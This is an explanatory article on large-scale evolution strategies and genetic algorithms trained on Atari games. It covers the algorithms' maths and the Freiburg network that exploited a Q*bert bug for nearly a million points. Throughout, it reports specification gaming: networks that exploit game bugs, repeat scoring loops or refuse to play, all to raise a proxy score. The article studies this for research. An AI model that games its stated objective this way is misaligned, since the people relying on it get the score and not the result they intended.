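# Large-scale evolution strategies and the bugs they found in Atari games

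## Atari games as a test for learning programs

Evolution strategies are search methods from the 1970s that improve a program by randomly changing its settings and moving towards the changes that score best. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used one at the University of Freiburg to train neural networks on eight Atari games, with 400 processors for each run. In Q*bert, a 1983 game about a creature that hops around a pyramid, one network triggered a bug that the researchers could not explain and gained close to a million points from it.

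In 2017 and 2018, several groups trained game-playing networks with forms of black-box search, which uses only the final score of each candidate network. The standard alternative, reinforcement learning (RL), learns from points as they arrive during play. Black-box search is cruder, but much of its appeal was that it could run on hundreds of processors at once. The Q*bert bug suggests that this extra computation made exploits, meaning ways of scoring that a game's designers never intended, more likely than they were under RL. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one run and the two kinds of method differ in more than computing power.

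### The Arcade Learning Environment

The experiments ran on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), free software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE runs games for the Atari 2600, a cartridge-based home console from 1977. It builds on Stella, an emulator that imitates the console's hardware closely enough to run the original cartridge code on a modern computer. The networks therefore play the same code that shops sold in the 1980s, including its bugs.

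The console had only 128 bytes of working memory, and a cartridge typically held two to four kilobytes of code, both tiny amounts by later standards. Training by mass trial and error depends on running the games quickly. The console draws 60 images a second, while ALE can run at up to 6,000, so an hour of play takes as little as 36 seconds.

At each step, a learning program receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels, and returns one of 18 joystick inputs, which combine nine stick positions with the button pressed or not. Many games need fewer inputs. The Farama Foundation's current documentation for *Qbert* lists six: do nothing, fire, and the four directions. ALE also reads the score and gives the program a reward, usually the change in score since the previous step.

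Bellemare and colleagues wanted tests made by an independent party, so that researchers could not tailor the task to their own algorithm. Commercial games suited this purpose well. The drawback of this independence is that the games' developers had children in mind and no reason to guard against a player that could try millions of games.

### The score as a stand-in for good play

A network in ALE is not told what a game is about and is trained only to increase its score. This often works, because designers award points for what they want players to do, but the score is a proxy for playing well, and it can rise without the play improving.

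In the first ALE experiments, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best policy in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis was to do nothing, because a player who refuses to play loses no points. In Tennis, the player can put off serving forever, which is one reason ALE can end a game after a set number of frames. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned of the opposite case, in which an agent maximises its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignores what a human would call the point of the game.

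This is a form of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the outcome its author intended. They include exploiting software bugs. A researcher who uses the score as the objective assumes that the game code awards points as the manual describes, and a bug makes that assumption false.

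Krakovna and colleagues point out that if Atari is only a benchmark for learning algorithms, a loophole does not matter, and finding one is even a good sign, because the algorithm's task was to score points. The loophole becomes a problem for anyone who wants the intended result. They also argue that a very good RL algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The Freiburg case raises the possibility that an old and simple algorithm might also find such a loophole, given enough processor time.

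### From the screen to the joystick

A policy is a function that maps the screen image to a joystick action. In these experiments it is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine which action it outputs. The Freiburg network had about 1.7 million parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

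A frame is one screen image and lasts a sixtieth of a second. Policies rarely choose a new action on every frame. Instead, the software repeats each action for several frames, which is called frame skipping. Chrabaszcz and colleagues repeated each action for four frames in most games, including Q*bert, so the network made 15 decisions a second. Following common practice, their software also merged pairs of successive frames to remove the console's flicker, shrank the result to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey, and stacked the last four such images to give the network some evidence of which way things were moving. The network therefore received only the brightness of the colours in Q*bert, a game about recolouring cubes.

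An episode is one game, from reset until the game ends or reaches a time limit. In games with several lives, researchers disagree about when a training episode should end. Some RL groups end it at every lost life to teach the agent to avoid dying. The Freiburg group let episodes run through all the lives so that the search could find strategies that span several of them. An exploit that sacrifices a life for points can only be worthwhile if the episode continues afterwards.

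The original console had no source of randomness, and neither does ALE. The same inputs from the same start always produce the same game, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they called the Brute, which stores the histories it has played and mostly repeats the best one. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points. DQN, the deep Q-network with which the company DeepMind made Atari a popular test for RL, averaged 673 under the same conditions. The Brute also outscored DQN in Asterix but scored lower in the other three games they tried.

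No-op starts are a common but weak defence against memorising. Before the policy takes over, the software waits for a random number of idle actions ("no-ops"), up to 30 in the Freiburg experiments, so that enemies and timers are in slightly different states when play begins. Even at four frames per action, 30 idle actions last two seconds, and the game is then as predictable as before. The Freiburg policy was also deterministic, always taking the action to which the network gave the highest value. If nothing else varies, such a network can play a given game in at most 31 different ways, one for each number of no-ops from 0 to 30.

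Machado and colleagues noted that varying the start does not stop an agent from exploiting a bug through a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Their example of a game where this can happen was Q*bert, on information from Ziyu Wang, and they published it the year before the Freiburg result. So at least some people in the field already knew that the game had bugs within reach of a well-timed player. (Their own remedy, sticky actions, makes the emulator repeat the previous action now and then throughout the game.)

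### Learning from each reward or from the final score

During each game, an RL agent records what was on the screen, what it did, and what reward followed. OpenAI's blog post *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes how such an agent learns. The policy assigns a probability to every action and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities, so it tries different actions in similar situations. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute how each weight affected the output. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that came before good results more likely. In Q*bert, a hop onto a fresh cube earns points at once, so the algorithm can credit that hop.

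A3C works broadly in this way. DQN estimates how many future points each action will earn and takes the action with the highest estimate. These are the two RL agents that the evolutionary experiments most often used for comparison. Both learn from the reward at individual steps, and both usually give distant rewards less weight than near ones.

Black-box search discards the record of each game except the total reward. In OpenAI's description, about a million numbers (the weights) go in and one (that total) comes out. The search tries many slightly different sets of weights, plays a game with each, and moves towards those that did well. Suppose one candidate finishes on 3,600 points and its neighbour on 4,100. The scores favour the second set of weights but don't show which of several hundred hops made the difference. OpenAI calls RL a guess-and-check on actions and evolution strategies a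 guess-and-check on parameters.

Evolution strategies learn little from each game. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method needed between three and ten times as much game data as A3C to match its final performance on most Atari games. But adding processors is easy, because each one can play a game alone and report a single number at the end. The RL methods of the time had to pass far more information back and forth.

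Evolution strategies skip backpropagation, which Salimans and colleagues estimate reduces computation by roughly a factor of three. They report that a one-hour run on hundreds of processors used about as much total computation as the published one-day A3C runs on far fewer. The search used many more frames than A3C with a similar amount of arithmetic, and it finished much sooner. The claim that black-box search found exploits because it had "more compute" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies frames, arithmetic or running time.

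Neither RL nor black-box search has access to what a game's designers wanted. Points from a bug count as much as points from skill, so either method can learn to exploit a bug if the agent finds it and the algorithm keeps the behaviour that earned the points. Any difference between the methods in exploiting bugs must arise in one of these two steps. For example, many RL agents clip every reward to plus or minus one, which makes a large bonus stand out less.

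### The rules of Q*bert

Gottlieb released Q*bert in arcades in 1982, and Parker Brothers brought it to the Atari 2600 a year later. The player moves Q*bert diagonally from cube to cube on a pyramid, and each landing can change a cube's colour. The round ends when every cube shows the destination colour, and a new pyramid appears. According to Arcade History's *Q*bert [Model PB5360]*, the home version's pyramid has six rows instead of the original's seven, which makes 21 cubes instead of 28.

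Parker Brothers' instruction manual for Q*bert (1983) describes five levels of four rounds each, after which the fifth level repeats. A cube reaches its destination colour after one landing on the first level and after two on the second. From the third level on, landing on a cube that has already reached that colour changes it again.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Changing a cube to the destination colour | 25 |
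| Catching the green ball, which briefly freezes the enemies | 100 |
| Catching Sam, who changes cubes back | 300 |
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | 500 |
| Completing a round | 3,100 |

A player earns 525 points for the 21 cubes in a first-level round and a 3,100-point bonus for completing them, so about 86 per cent of the total comes at the end. At 3,625 points a round, a million points would take some 275 rounds of ordinary play, with enemies that get faster in later rounds.

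Coily is a snake who hatches from a purple ball at the bottom of the pyramid and hunts Q*bert. According to the manual, the only way to get rid of him is to wait until he is close and then hop onto one of the flying discs beside the pyramid. The disc carries Q*bert to the top, and Coily falls into space. This earns as many points as recolouring 20 cubes. The number of discs varies with the level and round, which ought to limit how often a player can collect the reward.

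The manual mentions no time limit on a round and no penalty for leaving a pyramid unfinished, so a player who stays alive can stay on the same pyramid. Read literally, the rules also allow a small scoring loop, a cycle of play that earns points without progress. On the third level, a player who keeps landing on the same cube earns 25 points every second time, far less than the 3,100 points for moving on.

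A game of Q*bert on the Atari starts with four lives. Q*bert loses one when Coily or a red or purple ball hits him, or when he hops off the edge. After a fall, the next Q*bert starts at the top of the pyramid. The player earns an extra life for completing the first five rounds and another for every four rounds after that. The arcade machine instead awarded extra lives for reaching certain scores. The Freiburg group explained one of its two Q*bert exploits by saying that the points from killing Coily earned back a lost life. That explanation fits the arcade rule but conflicts with the rule in the Atari manual.

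## How evolution strategies and genetic algorithms train a player

Evolution strategies began as a procedure for physical experiments. In June 1964, students at the Technical University of Berlin used one to adjust a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow, where it did better than two more systematic methods. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) reduces the original procedure to two rules: all the variables are changed at once, mostly slightly and at random, and the new version is kept only if it is no worse than the old one. The same approach later produced a hot-water nozzle whose best shape was so strange that engineers took some time to work out why it performed well. Because the rules require no theory of the thing being improved, they can also be applied to a game of Q*bert.

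In the 1970s Schwefel introduced a version of evolution strategies with many candidates, written (μ, λ). It makes λ randomly changed offspring from μ parents, picks the best μ offspring as the next parents, and discards the old parents even if they were better. Many contemporaries thought it absurd to discard good solutions. One of Schwefel's arguments was that a computer with λ processors could test all the offspring at once. Hardly any expert at the time expected to be able to buy such a machine before the end of the century, but by 2017 researchers could rent hundreds of processors by the hour.

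The algorithms from 2017 and 2018 treat a policy network as a list of numbers, θ, and a game as a function F(θ) that returns the final score. They all create candidates by adding random noise to θ, but use the scores differently.

### OpenAI ES: estimating a gradient from scores

One update of the method that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017 goes as follows.

1. Draw a set of noise vectors ε. Each contains one random number per network parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
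2. For each noise vector, play one episode with the parameters θ + σε and another with θ − σε. The number σ, the step size, sets how far the candidates lie from θ.
3. Sort all the scores and replace each one with its rank.
4. Multiply each candidate's noise by its rank and add up the results. This gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the average score rises fastest.
5. Move θ a short way in that direction and start again.

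With n candidates in total, ranks r and a learning rate α that sets the length of the move, steps 4 and 5 are

$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha g .$$

The sum moves each parameter in the direction that tended to produce higher-ranked candidates. If the candidates whose noise raised a parameter mostly ranked above those whose noise lowered it, the products add up to a positive number and the parameter goes up. If the parameter made no difference, the positive and negative products roughly cancel. The same calculation runs for every parameter at once, using the same games.

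The score of a single network is a poor thing to take a gradient of, because it changes in jumps. A tiny change to the weights usually alters no action at all, and then at some point it alters one hop and with it the rest of the game. OpenAI ES therefore maximises the average score of the noisy copies around θ,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

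This average is a smoothed version of the score. The update formula estimates the average's gradient from samples, using ranks in place of the raw scores F.

Mirrored sampling plays each noise vector in both directions, ε and −ε, which makes the estimate less erratic. Suppose every candidate scores about 4,000 points. Without pairs, each noise vector would enter the sum with a weight of about 4,000. Because the random vectors don't balance exactly, the remainder would be large enough to hide the effect of the differences between scores. With pairs, ε and −ε cancel, leaving ε weighted only by the difference between their two scores.

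Ranking removes the influence of outliers and, according to OpenAI, makes the search less likely to settle early on a mediocre strategy. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) also uses ranking because games award points on very different scales. A perfect game of Pong ends at 21 points, while scores in Atlantis can pass a million, but with ranks the same settings can work for both games.

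Software for these methods usually centres the ranks around zero. The library estorch numbers the candidates from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best, divides by n − 1 and subtracts 0.5, so the worst gets −0.5 and the best 0.5. In an example from the documentation of another library, lagom, scores of 3, 14 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and −0.5. Chrabaszcz and colleagues instead describe ranks between 0 and 1. With mirrored pairs, this difference doesn't change the direction of the update, because a constant added to every rank multiplies both ε and −ε, and the two terms cancel.

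Two further details keep the search stable. The software shrinks all parameters slightly at each update (weight decay), because noise of a fixed size would have little effect on a network whose weights had grown large. It can also replace the plain gradient step with a standard optimiser such as Adam, which uses past gradients to adjust the step for each parameter. The noise size σ stays fixed because OpenAI's researchers saw no benefit from adapting it.

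### The resemblance to REINFORCE

The gradient formula of OpenAI ES has the same form as REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After a game of T randomly drawn actions with total reward R, where the network gave each action a probability p, the algorithm uses the estimate

$$R\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p(a_t;\theta),$$

which makes the actions of high-scoring games more probable. OpenAI ES draws at random too, but only once per game, and what it draws is the whole network $\tilde\theta = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$. The corresponding estimate is

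$$F(\tilde\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tilde\theta;\theta), \qquad \text{where} \quad \nabla_\theta \log p(\tilde\theta;\theta) = \frac{\tilde\theta-\theta}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

Substituting the right-hand expression gives F times ε divided by σ, which is the quantity OpenAI ES averages. In this sense, OpenAI ES is REINFORCE for an agent whose only action is to choose a set of weights before the game begins.

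Black-box search and RL are more alike than their names suggest. OpenAI ES and REINFORCE both estimate a gradient of the expected score, and both use random noise to try different behavior. They apply the noise at different points, which matters in long games. In the REINFORCE estimate, each of the game's T actions adds its own random term, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to T. A five-minute game at 15 decisions a second has 4,500 actions. The ES estimate contains a single noise vector however long the game lasts.

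OpenAI tested this on Pong by making each action last one, two, three or four frames, which changes the number of decisions per game by up to a factor of four. Training took around 100 updates in each case. The theoretical advantage is over plain REINFORCE, though. Practical RL agents reduce the variance by giving distant rewards less weight or by training a second estimate of how many points each situation is worth, but both methods introduce a bias when an action has consequences much later.

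ES has its own weakness with large numbers of parameters. Estimating a slope from random steps resembles finite differences, the method of nudging a variable and measuring the change in the result. For general problems without smooth gradients, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of variables. Ingo Rechenberg, who founded the field with Schwefel and others, found a similar relation for simple test functions in 1971. On that basis, using ES to train a network with 1.7 million parameters looks hopeless.

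OpenAI argues that the difficulty of the task matters more than the number of parameters. Suppose a model predicts one number from a set of inputs. Including every input twice doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, and ES behaves exactly as before if the noise and learning rate are suitably reduced. In OpenAI's Atari tests, the larger of two networks did slightly better on average. This shows that more parameters don't necessarily make ES perform worse, but it doesn't help predict which tasks will be easy for ES.

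### Canonical ES: averaging the best 50

Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to know whether the gradient calculations were needed. Their canonical ES is based on Rechenberg's scheme from the 1970s. At each update, the software makes 798 noisy copies of the current network, plays one episode with each, and sorts them by score. It then discards all but the top 50 and moves the network to their weighted mean.

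Each update tested 798 candidates because 399 of the 400 processors tested two each. The remaining processor measured how well the current network played.

With μ for the number of candidates kept and i for a candidate's place in the sorted list, the weights and the update are

$$w_i = \frac{\log(\mu+0.5)-\log i}{\sum_{j=1}^{\mu}\big(\log(\mu+0.5)-\log j\big)}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sigma\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

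The weights add up to 1 and fall quickly at first, then more slowly. For μ = 50, the top-ranked candidate gets 8.2 per cent of the total weight, the second 6.8 per cent and the fiftieth 0.02 per cent. The top ten together get about half.

The scheme has no learning rate, optimiser, mirrored pairs or weight decay. It also discards bad results, which OpenAI ES uses to determine which directions to avoid. The group tried keeping 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 400 candidates. The best number varied from game to game, but they settled on 50 for every game.

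Traditional evolution strategies also adjust the step size σ during training, taking larger steps while progress is easy and smaller ones near a good solution. The Freiburg group implemented a standard procedure for this, but it had little effect. Games take so long to play that a run had time for at most a few thousand updates, too few for σ to change much with 1.7 million parameters. The group therefore left the adjustment out of its description of the algorithm.

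### One update worked by hand

A toy example with two parameters shows how both methods treat an enormous score. The current parameters are θ = (1, 1), the step size is σ = 0.1, and six candidates play one game each. Candidate E happens to trigger a bug worth a million points. The noise values are round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, and they come in mirrored pairs (A with B, C with D, E with F). Canonical ES would draw six independent vectors, but its formula also works on mirrored pairs. In this example, it keeps the best three candidates instead of the best 50.

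| Candidate | Noise ε | Parameters θ + σε | Score | Rank weight in OpenAI ES | Weight in canonical ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.10, 1.05) | 600 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| B | (−1.0, −0.5) | (0.90, 0.95) | 300 | −0.3 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, 1.0) | (0.95, 1.10) | 500 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| D | (0.5, −1.0) | (1.05, 0.90) | 400 | −0.1 | 0 |
| E | (0.5, −1.5) | (1.05, 0.85) | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
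| F | (−0.5, 1.5) | (0.95, 1.15) | 200 | −0.5 | 0 |

OpenAI ES multiplies each noise vector by its rank weight and adds up the results. A and B together contribute (0.6, 0.3), C and D (−0.1, 0.2), and E and F (0.5, −1.5), for a sum of (1.0, −1.0). Dividing by nσ = 6 × 0.1 gives the gradient estimate (1.67, −1.67). With a learning rate of 0.03 and a plain gradient step instead of Adam, θ moves by (0.05, −0.05) to (1.05, 0.95).

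For canonical ES, the weighted sum of the noise from the three best candidates is 0.64 × (0.5, −1.5) + 0.28 × (1.0, 0.5) + 0.08 × (−0.5, 1.0) = (0.56, −0.74). Multiplying by σ gives a move of (0.056, −0.074), which leads to about (1.06, 0.93).

If E had scored 700 instead of a million, it would still rank first, so every weight in the table would be the same and both methods would end up at the same point.

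Without ranking, OpenAI ES needs a learning rate of 0.00006 to make the same move of (0.05, −0.05) when E scores 700 points. If E scores a million, the same learning rate produces a move of roughly (50, −150). The new parameters, about (51, −149), are far outside the region where candidates have been tested, and the other five games have almost no influence on the direction of the move.

A million-point bug therefore gets no more weight in the update than any other first-place score, though its size ensures that a lucky ordinary game can't outrank it. Learning speeds up when more candidates trigger the bug. If one of the 798 Freiburg candidates found it, that candidate's noise would get 8.2 per cent of the weight in the next update. If ten found it, they would take the top ten places and about half the weight.

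Canonical ES also gives the top-ranked candidate far more weight than OpenAI ES does. With 798 candidates, OpenAI ES's centred ranks would give the winner 0.25 per cent of the total absolute weight, about one thirty-third of its share in canonical ES. Canonical ES therefore responds much more strongly to a rare find, which may be pure luck because each candidate is ranked on a single game.

Neither form of the update keeps the winning candidate. In the toy case, both updates ended some distance from candidate E, which was at (1.05, 0.85). The next candidates are drawn from around the new θ, and if the bug needs very exact play, perhaps none of them will trigger it. Schwefel's critics had objected to this possibility of losing a better solution.

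### The Uber genetic algorithm: copying winners whole

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, a study from the AI laboratory of the taxi company Uber, used a simpler method still. Their genetic algorithm never averages anything. It keeps a population of separate networks and breeds from the best:

1. Play a full episode with each of about 1,000 networks.
2. Keep the 20 with the highest scores as parents. This is truncation selection.
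3. To make each new network, pick one of the 20 at random and add noise to its parameters: θ′ = θ + σε, with σ = 0.002. This is mutation.
4. Carry the single best network over unchanged. This is elitism.

Genetic algorithms often use crossover, which mixes the parameters of two or more parents in one offspring. Such and colleagues left it out to keep the method simple. Their networks had over four million parameters, far more than anyone had trained with a traditional genetic algorithm before. The team tested 36 groups of settings on six games, then chose one to use for every Atari game.

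In the toy case with two parents, the algorithm would select E and A. On average, half of the next generation would be slightly altered copies of E, at (1.05, 0.85), and the other half slightly altered copies of A. The algorithm would not blend E's strategy with any other candidate's. With 20 parents, each has the same chance of being picked for every new network, so a candidate that scored a million points would produce 5 per cent of the offspring on average, the same as the candidate in twentieth place.

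The genetic algorithm copies one network, the elite, unchanged into the next generation. Because a single game is an unreliable test, the software plays 30 more episodes with each of ten leading candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Unlike a rank, a mean depends on how large the scores are, so one freak result can outweigh 29 poor ones. For example, a network that hits a million-point bug in one game and scores 500 in the other 29 has a mean of about 33,800, well ahead of a network that reliably scores 5,000.

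Such and colleagues found that their algorithm played about as well overall as DQN, A3C and OpenAI ES on 13 games. The games did not include Q*bert, so the experiment provides no direct comparison with the Freiburg bug.

### How the processors share the work

The processors play their games independently, but each then needs the new θ. Calculating it requires the noise vector used to create each candidate, which has one number for every parameter in the network. For the Freiburg network, that is 1.7 million numbers per candidate, or nearly seven megabytes at the usual four bytes each. Every update involves 798 candidates.

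OpenAI's solution relies on the fact that a computer's random numbers aren't truly random. A fixed formula produces them from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The processors share their seeds before training begins. One update then runs like this:

1. Each processor generates its own noise from its seed, adds it to θ and plays an episode.
2. It sends the score, a single number, to all the others.
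3. Each processor uses the known seeds to recreate everybody else's noise.
4. Each one calculates the update for itself. They all have the same scores and the same noise, so they arrive at the same new θ.

The processors repeat some arithmetic to avoid sending large amounts of data. To save time, OpenAI had each processor generate a large block of random numbers at the start of training and take its noise vectors from random positions in the block. Vectors from different updates can overlap, so they are not strictly independent, but this caused no trouble in practice. The Freiburg group used the same technique.

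The amount of data sent between processors no longer depends on the size of the neural network, and adding processors shortens training almost in proportion. OpenAI showed this by training a simulated humanoid robot to walk, which took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total.

The Uber group also used seeds to store networks. Each network in their genetic algorithm comes from a random starting network plus a series of mutations, so it can be rebuilt from a list of seeds, one for the start and one per generation. This compressed the final Atari networks 8,000- to 50,000-fold, to a few thousand bytes each.

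Some waste remains because the update can't happen until the last game is over, and a few candidates may survive much longer than the rest. OpenAI therefore stopped every episode at a limit that it adjusted during training, for example to twice the average number of steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept a generous limit of 25,000 steps throughout, and they thought this was the main reason their version of OpenAI ES scored differently from the original. From the start of training, the fixed limit favoured policies that do well in long games.

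A candidate that finds a scoring loop gains more the longer its game continues. A limit of twice the average game length could therefore reduce its advantage over ordinary play, though it might still rank first. No one seems to have tested whether the limit affected the Q*bert result.

### Virtual batch normalisation

The search fails if the candidates play alike. When OpenAI's researchers added noise to the standard DeepMind network for Atari, they found that in some games the altered policies always chose the same action, whatever was on the screen. In Q*bert, for example, a policy that always moves left soon sends the character off the pyramid. If most candidates behave this way, their scores give little information about which changes to the network improve play.

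The remedy was virtual batch normalisation, which changes how signals pass through the network. For each internal signal x, the software measures the mean m and the spread s over a fixed set of screens and replaces x with

$$\frac{x-m}{s}.$$

This removes the part of the signal that is the same on every screen and amplifies the rest, so the network's output depends more on how the current screen differs from a typical one. Early in training, when the weights are still random, small changes in the picture then lead to different actions, and some candidates score a few points.

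Ordinary batch normalisation computes m and s from the examples the network is currently processing. Virtual batch normalisation computes them from a reference set chosen once, at the start. To build this set, the Freiburg software played the game with random actions and saved each screen with a probability of 1 per cent until it had 128. Every candidate has to process these screens before its game, but a game involves so many more screens that this adds little computation.

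Such and colleagues did without the technique because random changes already gave their genetic algorithm enough variety. They argue that ES needs it to estimate a gradient accurately. Even with it, adding noise to the weights explores differently from adding noise to the actions. OpenAI noted that in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that presses buttons at random occasionally picks up the first key, while a random network is very unlikely to. A network that reacts the same way each time it sees the same screen will repeat its habits all game, whether or not they are useful.

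### OpenAI's Atari results in 2017

OpenAI trained a separate network for each of 51 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. Each network trained on one billion frames, equivalent to 193 days of continuous play on the original console, which took about an hour on 720 processors. OpenAI compared the final scores with A3C's published results after a day of training. The evolution strategy did better in 23 games and worse in 28.

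The margins were often huge in both directions. In Kangaroo, ES scored 11,200 points and A3C scored 106. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, ES scored 9.5 and A3C scored 551.6. Q*bert was among the 28 games where A3C scored higher.

The count of 23 to 28 is a rough guide. Such and colleagues note that the A3C test games began at positions taken from human play, while the ES tests used no-op starts, as in training. Human starts are harder because the agent may never have seen those positions, so the comparison probably favors ES. The published scores also had no error bars.

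These results reflect the state of RL at the time. A3C dated from 2016, and by the end of 2017 researchers had already combined several improvements to DQN in an agent called Rainbow. People were surprised in 2017 that such a crude method could compete at all with the RL algorithms they were using, and finish in an hour.

Researchers have since built on both forms of ES. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) adds rewards for unfamiliar situations to the Freiburg algorithm. *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies variants of OpenAI ES to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

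## The Freiburg experiment and its Q*bert scores

OpenAI's evolution strategy did especially badly at Q*bert. After an hour of training in 2017, its network averaged 147.5 points, about what a player earns for recolouring six cubes. Eleven months later, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported scores thousands of times higher from a simpler algorithm, canonical ES. They were testing whether it could match OpenAI ES, not looking for exploits.

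### Eight games, two methods, three runs each

The group chose Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. It counted Pong and Breakout among the simple games and Q*bert and Alien among the complex ones. OpenAI had not published its Atari code, so the group wrote its own version of OpenAI ES with advice by email from Tim Salimans. The paper mainly compares canonical ES with this version.

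Both methods trained the same network, a slightly modified version of the one DeepMind had built for DQN. Three layers pick out local patterns in the image, a fourth combines them, and a last layer gives each joystick action a value. The fourth layer has 1.6 million of the 1.7 million parameters. Training started from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise that created each candidate had a standard deviation of 0.01, so a candidate differed only moderately from the network it came from.

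Each method had three training runs per game, each using 400 processors for 10 hours. The paper labels this "5 hours" because each processor had to test two candidates per update, so 800 processors could have done the same work in half the time. The "1 hour" results come from a copy of the network saved after two hours or one billion frames, whichever came first. This roughly matched OpenAI's budget of one hour on 720 processors.

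A full run therefore took 4,000 processor-hours. *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a follow-up from Freiburg by Fuks, Awad and colleagues, cites this figure as a drawback of the method. The 48 runs in the main comparison add up to 192,000 processor-hours, or 22 years on a single processor.

The limit of 25,000 steps per episode allowed about 28 minutes of Q*bert. After training, the group played 30 games with each final network, starting each game with up to 30 idle actions, and reported the mean score and standard deviation. It tested θ, the centre of the search, rather than whichever of the 798 candidates around it happened to score highest, so an exploit could appear in the final scores only if the network still used it after the 50 best candidates were averaged.

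### The Q*bert scores

Each entry is the mean of 30 games, followed by the standard deviation.

| Run, ranked by mean | Copy of OpenAI ES, "1 hour" | Canonical ES, "1 hour" | Copy of OpenAI ES, "5 hours" | Canonical ES, "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,275 ± 0 | 8,000 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 1,400 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 |
| Lowest | 1,250 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |

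Most of these scores are ordinary. A first-level round is worth 3,625 points, so 12,775 points is about three and a half rounds. Even the copy's worst network after "1 hour" scored eight times as much as OpenAI's original. The Q*bert scores clearly did not match OpenAI's, although the group thought its scores roughly matched across the eight games.

The group ranked the runs separately at each checkpoint, so a row does not follow one run through training. The best run after "1 hour" may not be the one that later reached 263,242. Still, longer training did not help every run. All three canonical ES networks averaged at least 5,850 points at the first checkpoint, and one of them ended at 5,137.

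### A mean of 263,242 and a score near a million

The preprint of February 2018 describes a network that exploits a bug to gain "close to 1 million" points within the episode limit. No such number appears in its table because the network triggered the bug in only some of its test games. According to the preprint, 22 of the 30 games produced a low score. The bug appeared in 8 games out of 30, according to the instructions for running the network that the GitHub user liorfuks posted with a copy of the code in *meta_pop*.

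The size of the successful scores follows from the mean. Thirty games at an average of 263,242 make a total of about 7.9 million points. If the 22 low games averaged L points and the 8 successful ones averaged H, then

$$8H + 22L = 30 \times 263{,}242, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H \approx 987{,}000 - 2.75\,L .$$

The low-scoring games hardly affect the estimated average for the successful games, which is 982,000 points if the low-scoring games averaged 2,000 and 971,000 if they averaged 6,000.

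The standard deviation provides a second equation. Suppose the scores form two tight clusters, with every successful game at H and every other game at L. A fraction p = 8/30 of the games is in the upper cluster, and the standard deviation is

$$s = (H-L)\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 0.442\,(H-L).$$

With s at 433,050, the clusters are about 979,000 points apart. Given the mean, the low games scored about 2,100 points and the successful ones about 981,000. If the standard deviation was computed with a divisor of 29 instead of 30, as some software does, those scores become 6,500 and 969,000. Either way, a successful game scored roughly 970,000 to 980,000 points, which agrees with the preprint's "close to 1 million".

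The two equations also confirm that the table and the text describe the same network. Nine successes would require the low games to have averaged less than zero, which is impossible in Q*bert. Seven would require them to have averaged about 24,000 points, which is higher than any other network's score in the table and too high to count as low. If the clusters are tight, only eight successes gives a plausible average for the low games.

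The estimate for the low games is much less certain than the estimate for the successful games, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Modest variation among the eight high scores would raise it by a couple of thousand points. Even so, the famous network probably played worse in a typical game than the best network from OpenAI ES, which scored 12,775 every time.

The network thus probably never scored the mean of 263,242. The mean is still the right figure for comparing average performance, while the near-million figure shows how many points the bug yielded when it worked. The near-million figure also depends on the 28-minute limit. If the points kept coming until the limit, the score would have increased with the length of the limit.

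Chrabaszcz and colleagues published the conference version in July 2018 with the same table, but left out the near-million score and the count of 22 low-scoring games. Readers of that version see a standard deviation 1.6 times the mean, with no explanation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also changed their explanation of the other Q*bert exploit, in which the player lures an enemy off the pyramid, and reported that someone had reproduced the million-point bug on an original console.

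### Thirty games with the same score

Nine of the twelve entries in the Q*bert table have a standard deviation of zero. The best network from OpenAI ES, for example, scored 12,775 points in each of its 30 games.

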